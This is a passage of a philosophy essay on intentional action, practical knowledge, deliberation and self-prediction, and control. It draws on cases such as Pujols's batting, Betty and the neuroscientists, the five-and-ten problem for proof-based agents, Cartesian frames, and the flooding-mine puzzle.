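3. So at 12:01, he is intentionally cleaning them (from the margin for error).
4. So at 12:01, he knows that he is intentionally cleaning them (from the strong thesis).
5. So at 12:02, he is intentionally cleaning them (from the margin for error).

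Repeating this step for 720 minutes leads to the conclusion that Sisyphus is intentionally cleaning the floors at midnight, when he is making them dirtier, so one of the assumptions must be false. Some philosophers reject the margin for error as too strict a requirement on knowledge. Piñeros Glasscock, along with Beddor and Pavese, rejects the strong thesis.

Their own condition is weaker. To clean the floors intentionally, Sisyphus must know that he is cleaning them, but he need not know that he is doing so intentionally. The argument then stops almost immediately:

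1. At noon, Sisyphus is intentionally cleaning the floors.
2. So at noon, he knows that he is cleaning them (from the weaker condition).
3. So at 12:01, he is cleaning them (from the margin for error).

To continue, we would need to establish that he is cleaning them intentionally at 12:01, and nothing in the argument does so.

Two examples give independent reasons to prefer the weaker condition. A dog searching for a buried bone may know that he is searching for it, but probably has no concept of acting intentionally. Pavese also describes a basketball player, Mary, who knows that a surgeon has put a device in her head. If the surgeon predicts that Mary will miss a shot, the device will take over her movements while she still feels in control. Mary shoots, and the device stays off. She takes the shot intentionally and knows that she is taking it, but she does not know that she is taking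 it intentionally, because for all she knows the device is on.

### What the weaker condition costs

The contradiction returns if some actions are always intentional. Anscombe thought greeting someone was such an action, whereas one can kick or offend someone by accident. Beddor and Pavese test this idea with the imagined case of Diogenes, whose job is to greet one new soul a minute in the Underworld. He starts at 9 a.m. with hearty greetings, becomes less and less enthusiastic, and at midnight does not greet the last arrival at all.

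Suppose that every greeting is intentional. Diogenes greets someone at 9 a.m., so he does it intentionally and, by the weaker condition, knows that he is greeting someone. By the margin for error, he also greets someone at 9:01. Repeating these steps minute by minute implies that he greets the person he ignores at midnight, which is a contradiction.

Anyone who accepts the weaker condition and the margin for error therefore has to deny that any action is always intentional. Beddor and Pavese argue that we should deny this anyway, because luck can intervene in any action. In their example, Glen is visiting a country where waving the right hand is a greeting and waving the left is an insult, but a taxi driver has told him the opposite. When he meets an acquaintance, he means to greet him by waving his left hand, but mixes up left and right and waves his right. Glen has greeted him, but only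 because one mistake cancelled out another, so the greeting is not intentional.

They suggest that greeting looked special because it may always involve an intention. A man who dangles a hook in the water for some other reason and happens to catch a fish has not been fishing, because he did not intend to catch one. But an action that involves an intention can still succeed by luck, as Glen's did.

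I find this consequence acceptable, because Glen's greeting does seem accidental. The consequence for Sisyphus is less attractive. Beddor and Pavese's account implies that there is a last moment at which he cleans the floors intentionally. Just after it, he is still cleaning them, but not intentionally, because the water is now so close to being too dirty that he no longer knows he is cleaning. Yet he is still trying to clean them, and succeeding, with the same mop and the same movements. Someone who did not already accept that intentional action requires knowledge would see no reason to say that he had stopped cleaning them on purpose.

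### A batter who usually fails

Sisyphus fails to know what he is doing only near the point where the water becomes too dirty. Shepherd and Carter (2022), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, argue that intentional action without knowledge is much more common than that. Their main example is the baseball player Albert Pujols. A batter gets a base hit when he hits the ball into play and reaches at least first base before the fielders can stop him. In 2003 Pujols had a batting average of .359, meaning he got a hit in 35.9 percent of his official attempts, while the average player got one in 26.3 percent.

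Pujols got 212 hits that season. Shepherd and Carter think he got many of them intentionally, because he was trying to get a hit and succeeded through talent and years of practice. But if he believes, as he swings, that he is getting a hit, this does not look like knowledge even when it is true, because he is wrong almost two times in three. He might sometimes know, for example if he sees the pitch early and recognises exactly how to hit it. The argument requires only that he gets some hits intentionally without knowing that he is getting them.

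Shepherd and Carter chose base hits rather than home runs because Pujols hit a home run in only 7.3 percent of his attempts that year, so a critic could say that his home runs were too lucky to be intentional. They hesitate to say that even the best golfer could make a hole-in-one intentionally, since the odds against a professional are about 3,000 to 1. Most of their examples have odds of success between near certainty and those of a lottery win. Michael Jordan made about half of his attempts at game-winning shots, compared with about 30 percent for a typical professional, and professional golfers hole slightly more than half of their eight-foot putts.

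A defender of the thesis could drop the requirement that knowledge be "safe", meaning roughly that the belief could not easily have been false. Shepherd and Carter answer that other theories of knowledge lead to the same conclusion. According to Ernest Sosa, knowledge comes from a highly reliable ability to form true beliefs. Shepherd and Carter suggest that such an ability must be right about 90 percent of the time, far above any batting average. Other philosophers say that knowing something requires ruling out the relevant alternatives. The most obvious alternative to getting a hit is hitting the ball straight to a fielder, and Pujols usually cannot rule this out as he swings.

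Kirley's case provides a partial defence of the thesis. What a batter should do often depends on what the pitcher is about to do, which the batter cannot know. His choice of how to swing is therefore partly a guess, and perhaps his hits are not fully intentional. This defence does not cover tasks without an opponent. In another of Shepherd and Carter's examples, Beth tries to crack eggs without letting any run down the side of the bowl, and she often fails. When she succeeds because she was careful, it is natural to say that she kept the counter clean on purpose, although she could not have known that she would succeed with this egg.

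### Why control and knowledge tolerate different rates of failure

We judge Pujols's control partly by comparing him with other people who try to do the same thing. Hitting a baseball is so difficult that a success rate of 36 percent is strong evidence of skill. But a belief does not become knowledge just because the question was difficult. If I correctly identify 36 percent of the birds in a forest where most people identify 26 percent, I am unusually good at it, but I do not know that the next bird is a thrush just because I think so.

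Most false beliefs are also easier to avoid than failures at bat. Instead of believing outright that he is getting a hit, Pujols could have a credence of 0.36, which would be well calibrated. But he cannot avoid failing at bat by making a more cautious attempt. Unless he gives up trying, he has to accept a high risk of failure.

Kelley bases a general argument on this difference. Knowledge requires enough "warrant", which is whatever distinguishes knowledge from mere true belief, and intentional action requires enough control. Both warrant and control come in degrees, so a defender of Anscombe's thesis has to show that anyone with enough control to act intentionally also has enough warrant to know what she is doing, not just some warrant. Kelley sees no reason why the two thresholds should always match, because we use the concept of knowledge mainly to assess beliefs and that of intentional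 action mainly to assess people for what they do.

Kelley's own example, which does not involve a high rate of failure, is of someone with an unsuspected natural talent who tries to solve a Rubik's cube for the first time, within a time limit. The novice has no reason to think she will succeed, but her talent keeps her on course throughout, and she finishes in time. Kelley thinks the novice was solving the cube intentionally from the start, although at first she had no right to believe that she was solving it.

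In 2022 Markos Valaris used a modal conception of control to argue that an agent who is in control of what she is doing knows that she is doing it. On this conception, an agent in control of doing something does it in all the relevant possible circumstances in which she tries, not only the actual ones. Her belief that she is doing it is then true in all those circumstances too, so it could not easily have been false, and knowledge requires this kind of safety. Valaris recognised that the circumstances relevant to control might differ from those relevant to knowledge, but he argued that because an agent's knowledge of her own action is practical, any possibility of failure that threatens her knowledge also threatens her control.

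Kelley replies that intentional action does not require complete control, so a threat to control does not always rule it out. Suppose that getting a hit intentionally requires success in at least 30 percent of the relevant circumstances, and that knowing one is getting a hit requires one's belief to be true in at least 90 percent of them. An agent who succeeds in 36 percent has enough control to get a hit intentionally, but the agent's belief is not safe enough to be knowledge, even if the two sets of circumstances are identical. Valaris's argument works if intentional action requires success in all the relevant circumstances, but that requirement would mean that Pujols never gets a hit intentionally.

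### Knowing that something is in progress

Thompson and Small argue that Davidson's example misrepresents what the agent needs to know. A person can be doing something that she never finishes. If I am driving to your house and my car breaks down on the way, I was still driving there. I can also be driving to your house while taking a wrong turn. On this view, practical knowledge is knowledge of a process under way, so an agent can have it without knowing that she will succeed.

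Kirley explains that this reply divides Davidson's example into two versions. In the ordinary version, the man checks the stack after writing. If only seven copies are legible, he takes them out and writes again on what remains. He knows all along that he is making ten copies, even if he doubts that the first attempt will produce all ten. In the desperate version, he has only one chance to write. He is making ten copies only if the writing is going through to the bottom, and he does not know that it is. Thompson and Small accept that he lacks knowledge in this version, but say that he also does not make the copies intentionally. Like someone who buys a lottery ticket, he knows that he can succeed only if this attempt is enough, and he does not know whether it is.

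Kirley objects that this confuses a success that surprises the agent with a fluke. A lottery winner's success does not come from knowing how to win, but the desperate copier may know how to make ten copies at once without knowing that he knows. To show that this is possible, Kirley describes Michelle, who has neglected the piano for years and wonders whether she still knows how to play Beethoven's *Moonlight Sonata*. She plays it from beginning to end. Although she is surprised, she is exercising a skill she had all along, and she plays the piece intentionally.

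A defender of Thompson and Small might say that Michelle gradually learns that she can play the piece by hearing herself play. Kirley answers with a deaf pianist who has the same doubts. She may play just as skilfully as Michelle, but she finds out that she succeeded only afterwards, when a friend listens to a recording.

A fluke need not be surprising either. Mike was almost certain to win at dice, but his win was a fluke by Kirley's standard. Kirley's chess player, Peter, also wins by a fluke. He remembers two procedures for an endgame and knows that exactly one of them forces checkmate, but he has no time to work out which, so he picks one arbitrarily and wins. Unlike the desperate copier, who has a good reason to press hard, Peter has no reason to prefer the procedure he picks, so his choice is not intelligent.

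Kirley's distinction is convincing, and it explains why confidence is a poor guide to control. It also shows why describing actions as processes does not help with Pujols. Once he swings at a pitch, he cannot remove the failed part and try again, so he resembles the desperate copier. Small requires an agent to know that success would be no accident, and thinks that failure would then be "some accident". But Pujols fails nearly two times in three, and those failures need not involve any accident.

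Shepherd and Carter reject the alternative view that Pujols knows he is getting a hit whatever happens to the ball. They agree with the philosopher Kim Frost that knowledge has to match the facts. Anscombe discusses writing "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut. If the chalk leaves no mark, she is not writing those words on the board, so she cannot know that she is.

### Fred in an experiment

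Philosophers on both sides of this debate rely heavily on their own judgements about cases. Kelley reports that Thomas Nadelhoffer tested what other people would say about Fred's lucky guess by giving 40 undergraduates three stories. In the original, Fred wants to prevent the reactor from exploding. In another, he is angry about losing his job at the plant and wants to make the reactor explode. In the third, he is playing a lottery machine. His chances of success are the same in all three, and he never knows the code.

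| Fred's aim | He typed the correct code intentionally | He achieved his aim intentionally |
|---|---|---|
| To prevent an explosion | 38% | 73% |
| To cause an explosion | 67% | 83% |
| To win $1,000,000 | 20% | 33% |

A similar experiment with 160 students found the same pattern. Nadelhoffer concluded that an action can be intentional without any skill or control. Kelley thinks it more likely that an action needs less control to count as intentional when the moral stakes are high. Many philosophers think that high stakes make it harder to know something, so if Kelley is right, high stakes can lower the threshold for intentional action while raising the threshold for knowledge.

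I doubt that we can learn much about control from these results. Any threshold low enough to include Fred would include almost everyone who succeeds at anything. The students may have been blaming the man who caused a meltdown, or reporting what Fred was trying to do. The second possibility would explain why 73 percent said that Fred prevented the explosion intentionally, while only 38 percent said that he typed the right code intentionally.

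Other cases involve things people do without paying attention. A driver going home on autopilot, or a cabinet-maker absorbed in his work, may respond skilfully to what is in front of him without forming any belief about what he is doing. Romy Vekony, Mele and David Rose tested the knowledge thesis against ordinary judgements, and Pavese cites their work when she discusses this objection.

### Weaker conditions

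Pavese answers the autopilot cases by requiring only that the agent be in a position to know what he is doing, so that he would know it if he formed the belief. The driver meets this condition, because he would immediately know that he was driving home if somebody asked him. But this change does not help with Pujols, because if he formed the belief that he was getting a hit, it would still be too likely to be false to count as knowledge.

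Pavese also proposed in 2020 that the agent need only know that he is sufficiently likely to succeed. Pujols, for example, could know that his swing has about a 36 percent chance of producing a hit. Shepherd and Carter reply that agents are often wrong about their chances. Ticha, a good but pessimistic basketball player, takes a shot with a 50 percent chance of going in but believes the chance is 25 percent. Marcus makes about 35 percent of his shots and is convinced that every one will go in. Both are wrong about their chances, but both sometimes score intentionally.

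A more defensible proposal is that the agent must know she is taking some means to her end. Pujols may not know that he is getting a hit, but he knows that he is swinging the bat in order to get one. The desperate copier knows that he is pressing hard in order to make ten copies, and Ticha knows that she is throwing the ball in order to score. Beddor and Pavese mention, as a possible concession to Davidson, a version that requires the agent to know only that she is taking a possible means. Pavese later adopted a condition of this kind in her own theory.

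The knowledge condition is less clear for basic actions, which we perform without doing anything else first. Pavese says a basic action is its own means, so someone lifting a finger knows that she is lifting it in order to lift it. To make this less trivial, she adds that the agent must think of the movement in a practical way that enables her to perform it. A person can wiggle her ears, for example, without knowing which muscles she uses.

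Kelley would ask why an agent's beliefs about her means must always amount to knowledge. The hardest case may be a patient whose hand has been numb and paralysed. Her doctor, reading somebody else's chart, tells her she will be able to move it at noon, and by coincidence he is right. At noon she clenches her fist. Beddor and Pavese point out that she would normally feel her hand close, and so would know by then what she was doing. If her hand is still too numb to feel anything, they think it less clear that she clenches it intentionally. She surely knows she is trying to clench it. But if trying counts as a means, the knowledge condition is so easy to meet that meeting it shows almost nothing about her control over her hand.

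Another way to weaken the thesis is to allow exceptions. John Schwenkler holds that people who act intentionally normally know what they are doing, and that exceptions are very unusual. The example of Beth's eggs suggests that they are quite ordinary. Beddor and Pavese also point out that a knowledge condition with exceptions cannot settle the difficult cases, because we would first have to decide whether each case was an exception.

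The requirement that agents know they are taking a possible means therefore holds up best, at least for actions that involve several steps. But it does not distinguish control from luck. Fred knows that he is typing ten digits in order to shut the reactor down, and that this might work, so he meets the condition just as Pujols does. But he does not know how to shut it down. Pavese and Kirley both also require knowledge how, and Kirley holds that this knowledge separates a skilled success from a fluke.

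Knowledge of the means matters more when a task takes a long time. Pavese gives the example of an unprepared student who knows that he is answering questions in order to take an exam, but is not fully in control of taking it. She thinks full control requires that at each stage he know, or be in a position to know, how what he is doing contributes to the next. Someone who loses track of this partway through cannot tell which step comes next, or whether the last one needs repeating. Pujols does not have this problem because his swing takes only a fraction of a second.

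## Checking what the agent believes about its own choices

An agent may know how to do something but never do it because the agent does not regard it as an option. Fred knew how to turn the valve that would have stopped the explosion, but he was convinced that he could never bring himself to do it.

Deliberation is reasoning aimed at deciding what to do. In *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, Kapitan (1986) argues that anyone who deliberates about an action assumes two things. He assumes that the action is open, meaning that nothing he believes implies that he will do it or that he won't. He also assumes that his choice is effective, meaning that he would do it if and only if he chose to.

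Either condition can fail without the other. In an ice cream shop, Nadia believes that she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose to. But chocolate gives her a rash and she dislikes the taste, and she has concluded that these facts will cause her not to choose it. Her choice would be effective, but chocolate is not open to her, so she does not deliberate about it. In another of Kapitan's examples, a man sits in a room with one door, which he believes is locked. He knows that at 11 a.m. it will either fly open or stay locked. He cannot infer from his beliefs which will happen, but he still cannot deliberate about whether to open it then, because his choice would make no difference.

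### Deliberating while believing in determinism

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Richard Taylor and Peter van Inwagen argued that a deliberator must think that nothing has yet fixed what she will do. If they are right, determinists hold contradictory beliefs whenever they deliberate.

Kapitan's condition avoids this because it concerns only what the agent's beliefs rule out. A hiker at a fork may believe that the past has already fixed which path he will take, but as long as he does not know which path that is, his beliefs rule out neither. Similarly, Fred knew that some code would work, but not which one.

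Kapitan tests the condition with a case in which an astrologer has convinced Nadia that the stars have already ruled out her choosing one particular flavour of the 32 remaining. She does not know which one. On Taylor and van Inwagen's view, she cannot rationally deliberate about her order. Kapitan finds this unreasonable, since Nadia is hungry, has definite tastes, and will get ice cream only if she chooses some.

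Agents also forget what they believe. Suppose Mr Hawkins decides at 10 a.m. to take his son bowling at 3 p.m., but by 2:44 p.m. he has forgotten this and wonders whether to play golf at 3. His stored beliefs rule out golf, yet he is deliberating about it. Kapitan therefore requires only that a deliberating agent take his beliefs to leave the action open.

Dana Nelkin and Derk Pereboom have proposed similar conditions. Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, defends Pereboom's version, in which a proposition is "settled" for an agent who believes it and disregards any remaining doubt while deliberating.

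| Account | When an action is open | When deciding makes a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Kapitan | The agent takes its beliefs to rule out neither doing the action nor not doing it | It believes it would do the action if and only if it chose to |
| Nelkin | It believes it has several alternatives to choose from | It believes its deliberation explains why it does one thing rather than another |
| Pereboom | It is not certain whether it will do the action, and does not believe that anything settled for it rules the action out | It believes that if it judged the action best, it would normally do it for that reason |

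These accounts can give different results for someone who expects a last-second impulse to determine her choice, whatever conclusion she reaches. She would still do whatever she chose, so she meets Kapitan's condition. But her reasoning would not explain her choice, so she fails Nelkin's. Whether she meets Pereboom's depends on whether such impulses count as normal.

The condition on efficacy also answers an example of van Inwagen's. A man in a room with two doors knows that one is locked, but not which. He can deliberate about which door to try, but apparently not about which door to leave by. A determinist seems to be in the same position, since she believes that all her options but one are closed. But the man cannot believe that he would leave by whichever door he judged best, whereas the determinist can believe that she would take whichever option she judged best, because determinism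 does not imply that her judgement has no effect on what she does.

### Betty and the neuroscientists

Cohen's *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation* offers a counterexample to all these accounts. Betty can press a left button to receive $1,000 or a right button to send $1,000 to Oxfam. She believes that neuroscientists have picked a button by tossing a coin, and that while she deliberates they will make her more or less selfish so that she decides to press the one they picked. They will not alter her judgement about which button it would be best to press. She does not know which button they picked, and she believes she will press whichever one she decides to press.

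Cohen argues that Betty meets every condition in the table but still cannot rationally deliberate about which button to press. He relies on a general principle. Suppose you believe that somebody else will do one of two things, that one would guarantee some event and the other would prevent it, and that you cannot influence which one they do. Then you cannot rationally deliberate about whether to let the event happen. For example, suppose Alex is watching billiards on television and knows that the player's next shot will pocket either the 14 ball or the 7 ball. Alex cannot rationally deliberate about which ball to allow into the pocket.

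Cohen then changes Betty's beliefs in stages. In the second version she believes that neuroscientists programmed her at the start of her life, in the third she believes that her community's training practices fixed her choice, and in the last she believes simply that determinism is true. He sees no relevant difference between any two neighbouring versions and concludes that someone who believes in determinism cannot rationally deliberate.

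Caruso replies that Betty can deliberate in all four versions. Nothing Alex does affects the billiards, whereas Betty presses a button because she decides to. Caruso holds that rational deliberation requires only that the causes of an action pass through the agent's own decision-making. Cohen had anticipated an exception for the agent's own decisions and thought it ad hoc, though he did not expect his opponents to agree. Caruso also cites his own experience of rationally deliberating about what to wear that morning while believing in determinism.

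Other philosophers accept that Betty cannot deliberate when neuroscientists manipulate her, but deny that ordinary determinism has the same effect. Cohen asks why it should matter that the interference comes from people. If Betty thought the neuroscientists were unconscious, she would surely be no better able to deliberate.

But one difference has nothing to do with people. Cohen stipulates that Betty will press the left button if the neuroscientists strengthen her selfishness and the right button if they weaken it, whatever she judges best. She should therefore expect to press the left button half the time, whether or not she judges it best. Her judgement makes no more difference than Mike's way of throwing his dice. Most determinists, by contrast, expect that if they had judged differently, they would usually have acted differently.

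Cohen says that Betty still meets Pereboom's condition, because it concerns only what she would do under normal conditions and she does not think hers are normal. That is a good reason to tighten the condition by requiring the agent to believe that its judgement makes a difference in its actual circumstances. An ordinary determinist would meet this stricter condition, but Betty would not.

### Whether the agent must believe that it can

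Van Inwagen claimed that all philosophers who had thought about deliberation agreed that nobody can deliberate about an action without believing it is possible to perform it. Levy rejects this claim in *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis*.

An example in *Sceptical Deliberations* (Chevarie-Cossette, 2020) shows why it is too strong to require deliberating agents to believe that they can take each option and that their choice will be effective. James is deciding whether to walk to work along Oxford Street or Divinity Street. He has no belief about whether either street is blocked, but assumes for practical purposes that both are clear, which is reasonable because he has no evidence that they aren't. James has neither of the required beliefs, but there is nothing wrong with his deliberation.

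Chevarie-Cossette therefore replaces the required beliefs with the absence of contrary ones. James must not believe that one of the streets is blocked, or that he would fail to take the street he chose. This condition also fits Davidson's example of a man who presses hard in the hope of making ten carbon copies, without believing that he can. But there are limits to what an agent may assume. James cannot sensibly decide to buy a yacht on the assumption that he will win the lottery.

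Chevarie-Cossette also argues that Cohen and Pereboom ask the wrong question about determinism. A determinist may reasonably, even if mistakenly, think that determinism leaves her with real alternatives. The difficult case is someone like Skye, who thinks she never has alternatives. She is choosing between a run and a swim and believes that she cannot do one of them. When she decides to run, she does not yet believe that she will, so for all she knows, running is the one she cannot do. That makes her decision a poor basis for planning. The problem soon goes away if she becomes confident that she will run. It lasts longer if she decides to visit her mother in a fortnight and suspects that she will not go, because she must then also suspect that she cannot.

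Skye's defenders can reply that this argument uses "can" in a sense that does not matter for planning. Skye thinks the past may have ruled out her running, but she can still believe that she would run if she decided to. A blocked street is different, because James would fail to walk down it even if he decided to. An observer assessing Skye's control has to know whether her decisions affect what she does. Her view of free will matters only if it stops her from considering one of her options.

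### Whether a deliberating agent can predict its own choice

Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argued that an agent cannot usefully have any credence, such as 70 percent, about which of its present options it will choose. Levi's slogan for this view was "deliberation crowds out prediction". The view is stronger than the requirement that an agent not be certain of its choice.

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, sets out their argument from betting. We often measure someone's credence by the odds at which she is willing to bet. But suppose that vanilla ice cream is worth $5 to Nadia and strawberry $4, and we offer her two bets that she will order strawberry:

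- She gains $2 if she orders strawberry and loses $18 if she doesn't. If she accepts and orders strawberry, she gets $6 of value, which is better than $5 of vanilla, so she accepts. At these odds, a bet on something outside her control would be worth taking only if she were at least 90 percent confident.
- She gains 50 cents if she orders strawberry and loses 50 cents if she doesn't. Strawberry and the winnings are worth only $4.50, so she declines and orders vanilla. At these odds, any credence above 50 percent would make an ordinary bet worth taking.

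The usual interpretation of her answers implies that her credence is both at least 90 percent and at most 50 percent. Her willingness to bet depends on how much she can win, not on the odds, so it does not reveal a credence.

Levi and Spohn also argued that these credences would be useless. To assess strawberry, Nadia needs to know how good it would be if she ordered it, not how likely she is to order it. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, a reply to Rabinowicz, Levi insists that this is the main point. He and Spohn call such credences incoherent only under further assumptions.

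Rabinowicz concludes that deliberation leaves room for self-prediction. The philosopher James Joyce objected that Levi's argument relies on a faulty account of how to measure belief. In Nadia's case, the first bet pays her to order strawberry, so it changes the confidence we are trying to measure. She could still have been 80 percent confident before we offered the bet that she would order vanilla, because she usually does.

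Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* answers a wider range of arguments for the thesis, including those from the nature of agency and from decision theory. Gaps in an agent's credences are also hard to confine to her own choices. If Nadia has no credence about whether she will order strawberry, it is unclear how she could have one about whether the shop will sell its last scoop of strawberry today.

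Some of this disagreement is about words. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* argues that the thesis is correct if we define credence by dispositions to bet, as Frank Ramsey did, but fails if we define it more broadly. Joyce held that a free agent may disregard evidence about what she is likely to do, which the paper treats as Levi's thesis in different terms. Vavova likewise presents the thesis as the claim that it is not rational, while deliberating, to take into account evidence of what you are likely to do. On this version, Nadia can be fairly sure that she will order vanilla, but should not treat this as a reason to order it.

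Certainty about what one will do threatens deliberation more than an intermediate credence does. Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, imagines someone who knows she will not finish a paper without a deadline. She can still consider her reasons for finishing it, because this time might be the exception. If a perfect brain scan made her certain she would not finish, there would seem to be no point in considering them. Baker adds that this applies only to predictions based on something other than her own deliberation. Once she has decided to finish the paper, that decision may be her reason for predicting that she will.

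*Prediction and Decision* (2026) distinguishes predicting an action from deciding on it with the case of a volunteer who has a chip in his brain. The neuroscientists who control the chip tell him they will send him for a walk at lunchtime. He believes them and so predicts he will walk, but he has not decided to. His prediction rests on evidence, whereas a decision would rest on his reasons for walking.

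Even a correct prediction does not show that the agent has no alternative. Baker reports David Hunt's objection that "I will do it" does not imply "I cannot avoid doing it". Fred makes a mistake of this kind if he infers that he can't turn the valve from the fact that he won't. The less he considers the valve, the more accurate his prediction becomes, though he may have been able to turn it all along.

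### The five-and-ten problem

A computer program can make a similar mistake even if all its beliefs are true. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with an agent that cares only about money and can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, so it should take the ten.

Suppose the agent knows its own program, which spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get x dollars, and if I take the ten I get y dollars". If the program proves one in which x is greater than y, the agent takes the five. Otherwise, it takes the ten.

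Now consider the statement S: "if I take the five I get 5 dollars, and if I take the ten I get 0 dollars". In standard logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. The agent can therefore reason about its own program like this:

1. Suppose that S has a proof short enough for me to find.
2. Then I will find it, or another proof that favours the five, and take the five.
3. I will get 5 dollars, so the first half of S is true.
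4. I will not take the ten, so the second half of S is true as well.
5. So if S is provable, S is true.

Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if a sufficiently powerful formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S itself. Given enough time, the agent therefore finds a proof of S and takes the five. It has proved that it gets nothing if it takes the ten, which is true only because it never takes the ten. Further thought does not help, because the agent has no false belief to correct. It needed to know what *would* happen if it took the ten, and the "if" of standard logic does not express that.

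*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a remedy in which the agent is willing to defy any proof about what it will do. We could add a rule that makes the program first search for a proof that it will not take the ten, and take the ten if it finds one. The agent knows that it gets 10 dollars if it takes the ten. If it could also prove S, that it would get 0 dollars if it took the ten, it could combine the two to prove that it never takes the ten. The new rule would then make it take the ten, so it would have proved something false. If the agent's reasoning is sound, it will therefore never find these proofs.

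The rule keeps the ten open in roughly Kapitan's sense, because the agent cannot rule it out before choosing. The rule also limits what the agent can foresee about itself. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers a broader claim of this kind, that a free agent's actions are not always predictable, even from full information about the agent and its situation, and even if the agent never chooses at random.

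The problem also arises for agents that use probabilities. The probability of an outcome B given an action A is P(B and A) / P(A). If the agent is certain that it will take the five, its credence that it will take the ten is 0, so the probability of any outcome given that it takes the ten is 0/0. The expected value of taking the ten is therefore undefined. If the program assigns it a value of 0 dollars, it will go on taking the five and never discover its mistake.

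Occasional random choice prevents this. If the agent picks a bill at random in 1 percent of its decisions, it takes the ten at least once every 200 decisions on average. Its credence that it will take the ten is then above zero, and it correctly calculates the expected value of taking it as 10 dollars.

However, random choice reduces the agent's control. If one of two buttons shuts a reactor down and the other damages it, an agent that chooses at random 1 percent of the time will press the wrong button once in 200 decisions on average, even if its judgement is perfect. Over 100 decisions, it has about a 39 percent chance of pressing the wrong button at least once.

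Random trials can also mislead the agent. Suppose a bank can inspect a program and lends only to programs that reliably repay. A program that normally defaults, and repays only in random trials, will find that repaying never brings it another loan. It may conclude that repaying is worthless, although a policy of always repaying would have got it all the loans it wanted.

### What an agent can observe and what it can control

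The rule of defying proofs works because an agent cannot base a choice on a fact that the choice itself settles. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, prove a general result of this kind. A Cartesian frame is a table with a row for each of the agent's options and a column for each possible environment. Each cell contains the world that results from that option in that environment. Here is a frame with two options and two environments:

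| | Cold weather | Warm weather |
|---|---|---|
| Switch heater on | Heater on, cold weather | Heater on, warm weather |
| Leave heater off | Heater off, cold weather | Heater off, warm weather |

Any fact about the world corresponds to a set of possible worlds, namely those in which it is true. Garrabrant and colleagues define control and observation for such a set, T:

- The agent controls T if some option puts the world in T in every environment, and some option keeps it out of T in every environment.
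- The agent observes T if, for any options a and b, it also has an option that gives the same world as a whenever the result is in T, and the same world as b whenever it is not.

In this frame the agent controls whether the heater is on, because one row guarantees that it is and the other guarantees that it isn't. The agent does not control the weather. It does not observe the weather either, because it has no option to switch the heater on only if the weather is cold. If we add the rows "on only if cold" and "on only if warm", the agent observes the weather and still controls the heater.

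The theorem is that no set is both controlled and observed if there is at least one possible environment. Suppose the agent could both control and observe whether the heater is on. Let a be the option of leaving it off and b the option of switching it on. By the definition of observation, the agent would need an option that gives the same world as a if the heater is on, and the same world as b if it is off. The heater would then have to be off if it was on and on if it was off, which is impossible in any environment. The same argument works for every set that the agent controls.

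An agent may neither control nor observe a fact, such as the weather in the original table. An agent can also observe a fact that it can guarantee but not prevent, such as the heater being either on or off.

Under the theorem, a thermostat can still detect that its heater is on and use that information for its next choice. That choice has its own frame, in which the earlier choice is part of the environment. The theorem also does not establish Levi's thesis, because an agent might be 80 percent confident that it will switch the heater on without thereby gaining the impossible option.

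To control an outcome in this sense, an agent must also be able to ensure it in every environment, which is too strict for many claims of control. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) extends the frames to several agents and adds a weaker notion, "manageability". An agent can manage an outcome if it can ensure that outcome when the others behave in particular ways with a given level of certainty. For example, when Fred and Ann each had a choice of two codes and had to type the same one, Fred did not control the shutdown, because Ann might have typed the other code. But if she was 95 percent likely to type the first code, he could manage the shutdown at that level by typing it too.

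## Judging whether the agent acted well, and whether ignorance excuses it

An agent that does not control whether the best outcome happens still has to act, and we can judge how well it acts. Philosophers often test their views about this on a case that Derek Parfit credited to Donald Regan and that *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) brought to wider attention.

Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B of a flooding mine, and a rescuer has enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If she blocks the shaft they are in, all ten survive. If she blocks the other one, all the water flows into theirs and they all drown. If she blocks neither, both shafts half fill and only the lowest miner drowns. In Shaffer's version, her information makes the two shafts equally likely, which gives these averages:

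| Action | Saved if miners are in A | Saved if miners are in B | Average number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

*An argument against conditional accounts of ability* raises the question of whether the rescuer can save all ten miners. On a simple analysis, she can do this if an attempt would succeed. But an attempt would mean picking a shaft arbitrarily, so the answer depends on which one she would happen to pick. A more informative test is whether she has a uniform strategy, one that works wherever the miners are. Blocking neither shaft saves nine in either case, so she can guarantee that nine survive. No strategy available to her saves all ten in both cases, so she does not control whether they all survive.

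### Two standards for a good choice

Suppose the miners are in fact in shaft A. According to objectivists, an agent ought to do whatever is best given all the facts, including facts nobody knows, so the rescuer ought to block shaft A. According to subjectivists, what she ought to do depends on her information, so she ought to block neither.

Subjectivists complain that the rescuer cannot use the objective standard, because she does not know which shaft it requires her to block. G. E. Moore answered this complaint in 1912 by arguing that we may be justified in saying that we ought to do something if it is probably the best action given the facts. Kolodny and MacFarlane point out that this does not help the rescuer. Blocking neither shaft is clearly the sensible choice, yet she is certain that it is not the best action given the facts, since blocking the right shaft would save everyone.

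Even where Moore's reply applies, following it can be reckless. Suppose a driver approaches a blind crossing on a country road, and there is very probably no other car. Speeding through is very probably the best action given the facts, but she should still slow down. If the only risk were splashing through a puddle, speeding through might be reasonable, even though the probabilities and the order of the outcomes from best to worst would be the same. A good decision also depends on how much worse a crash is than a short delay, which a verdict about the best action given the facts leaves out.

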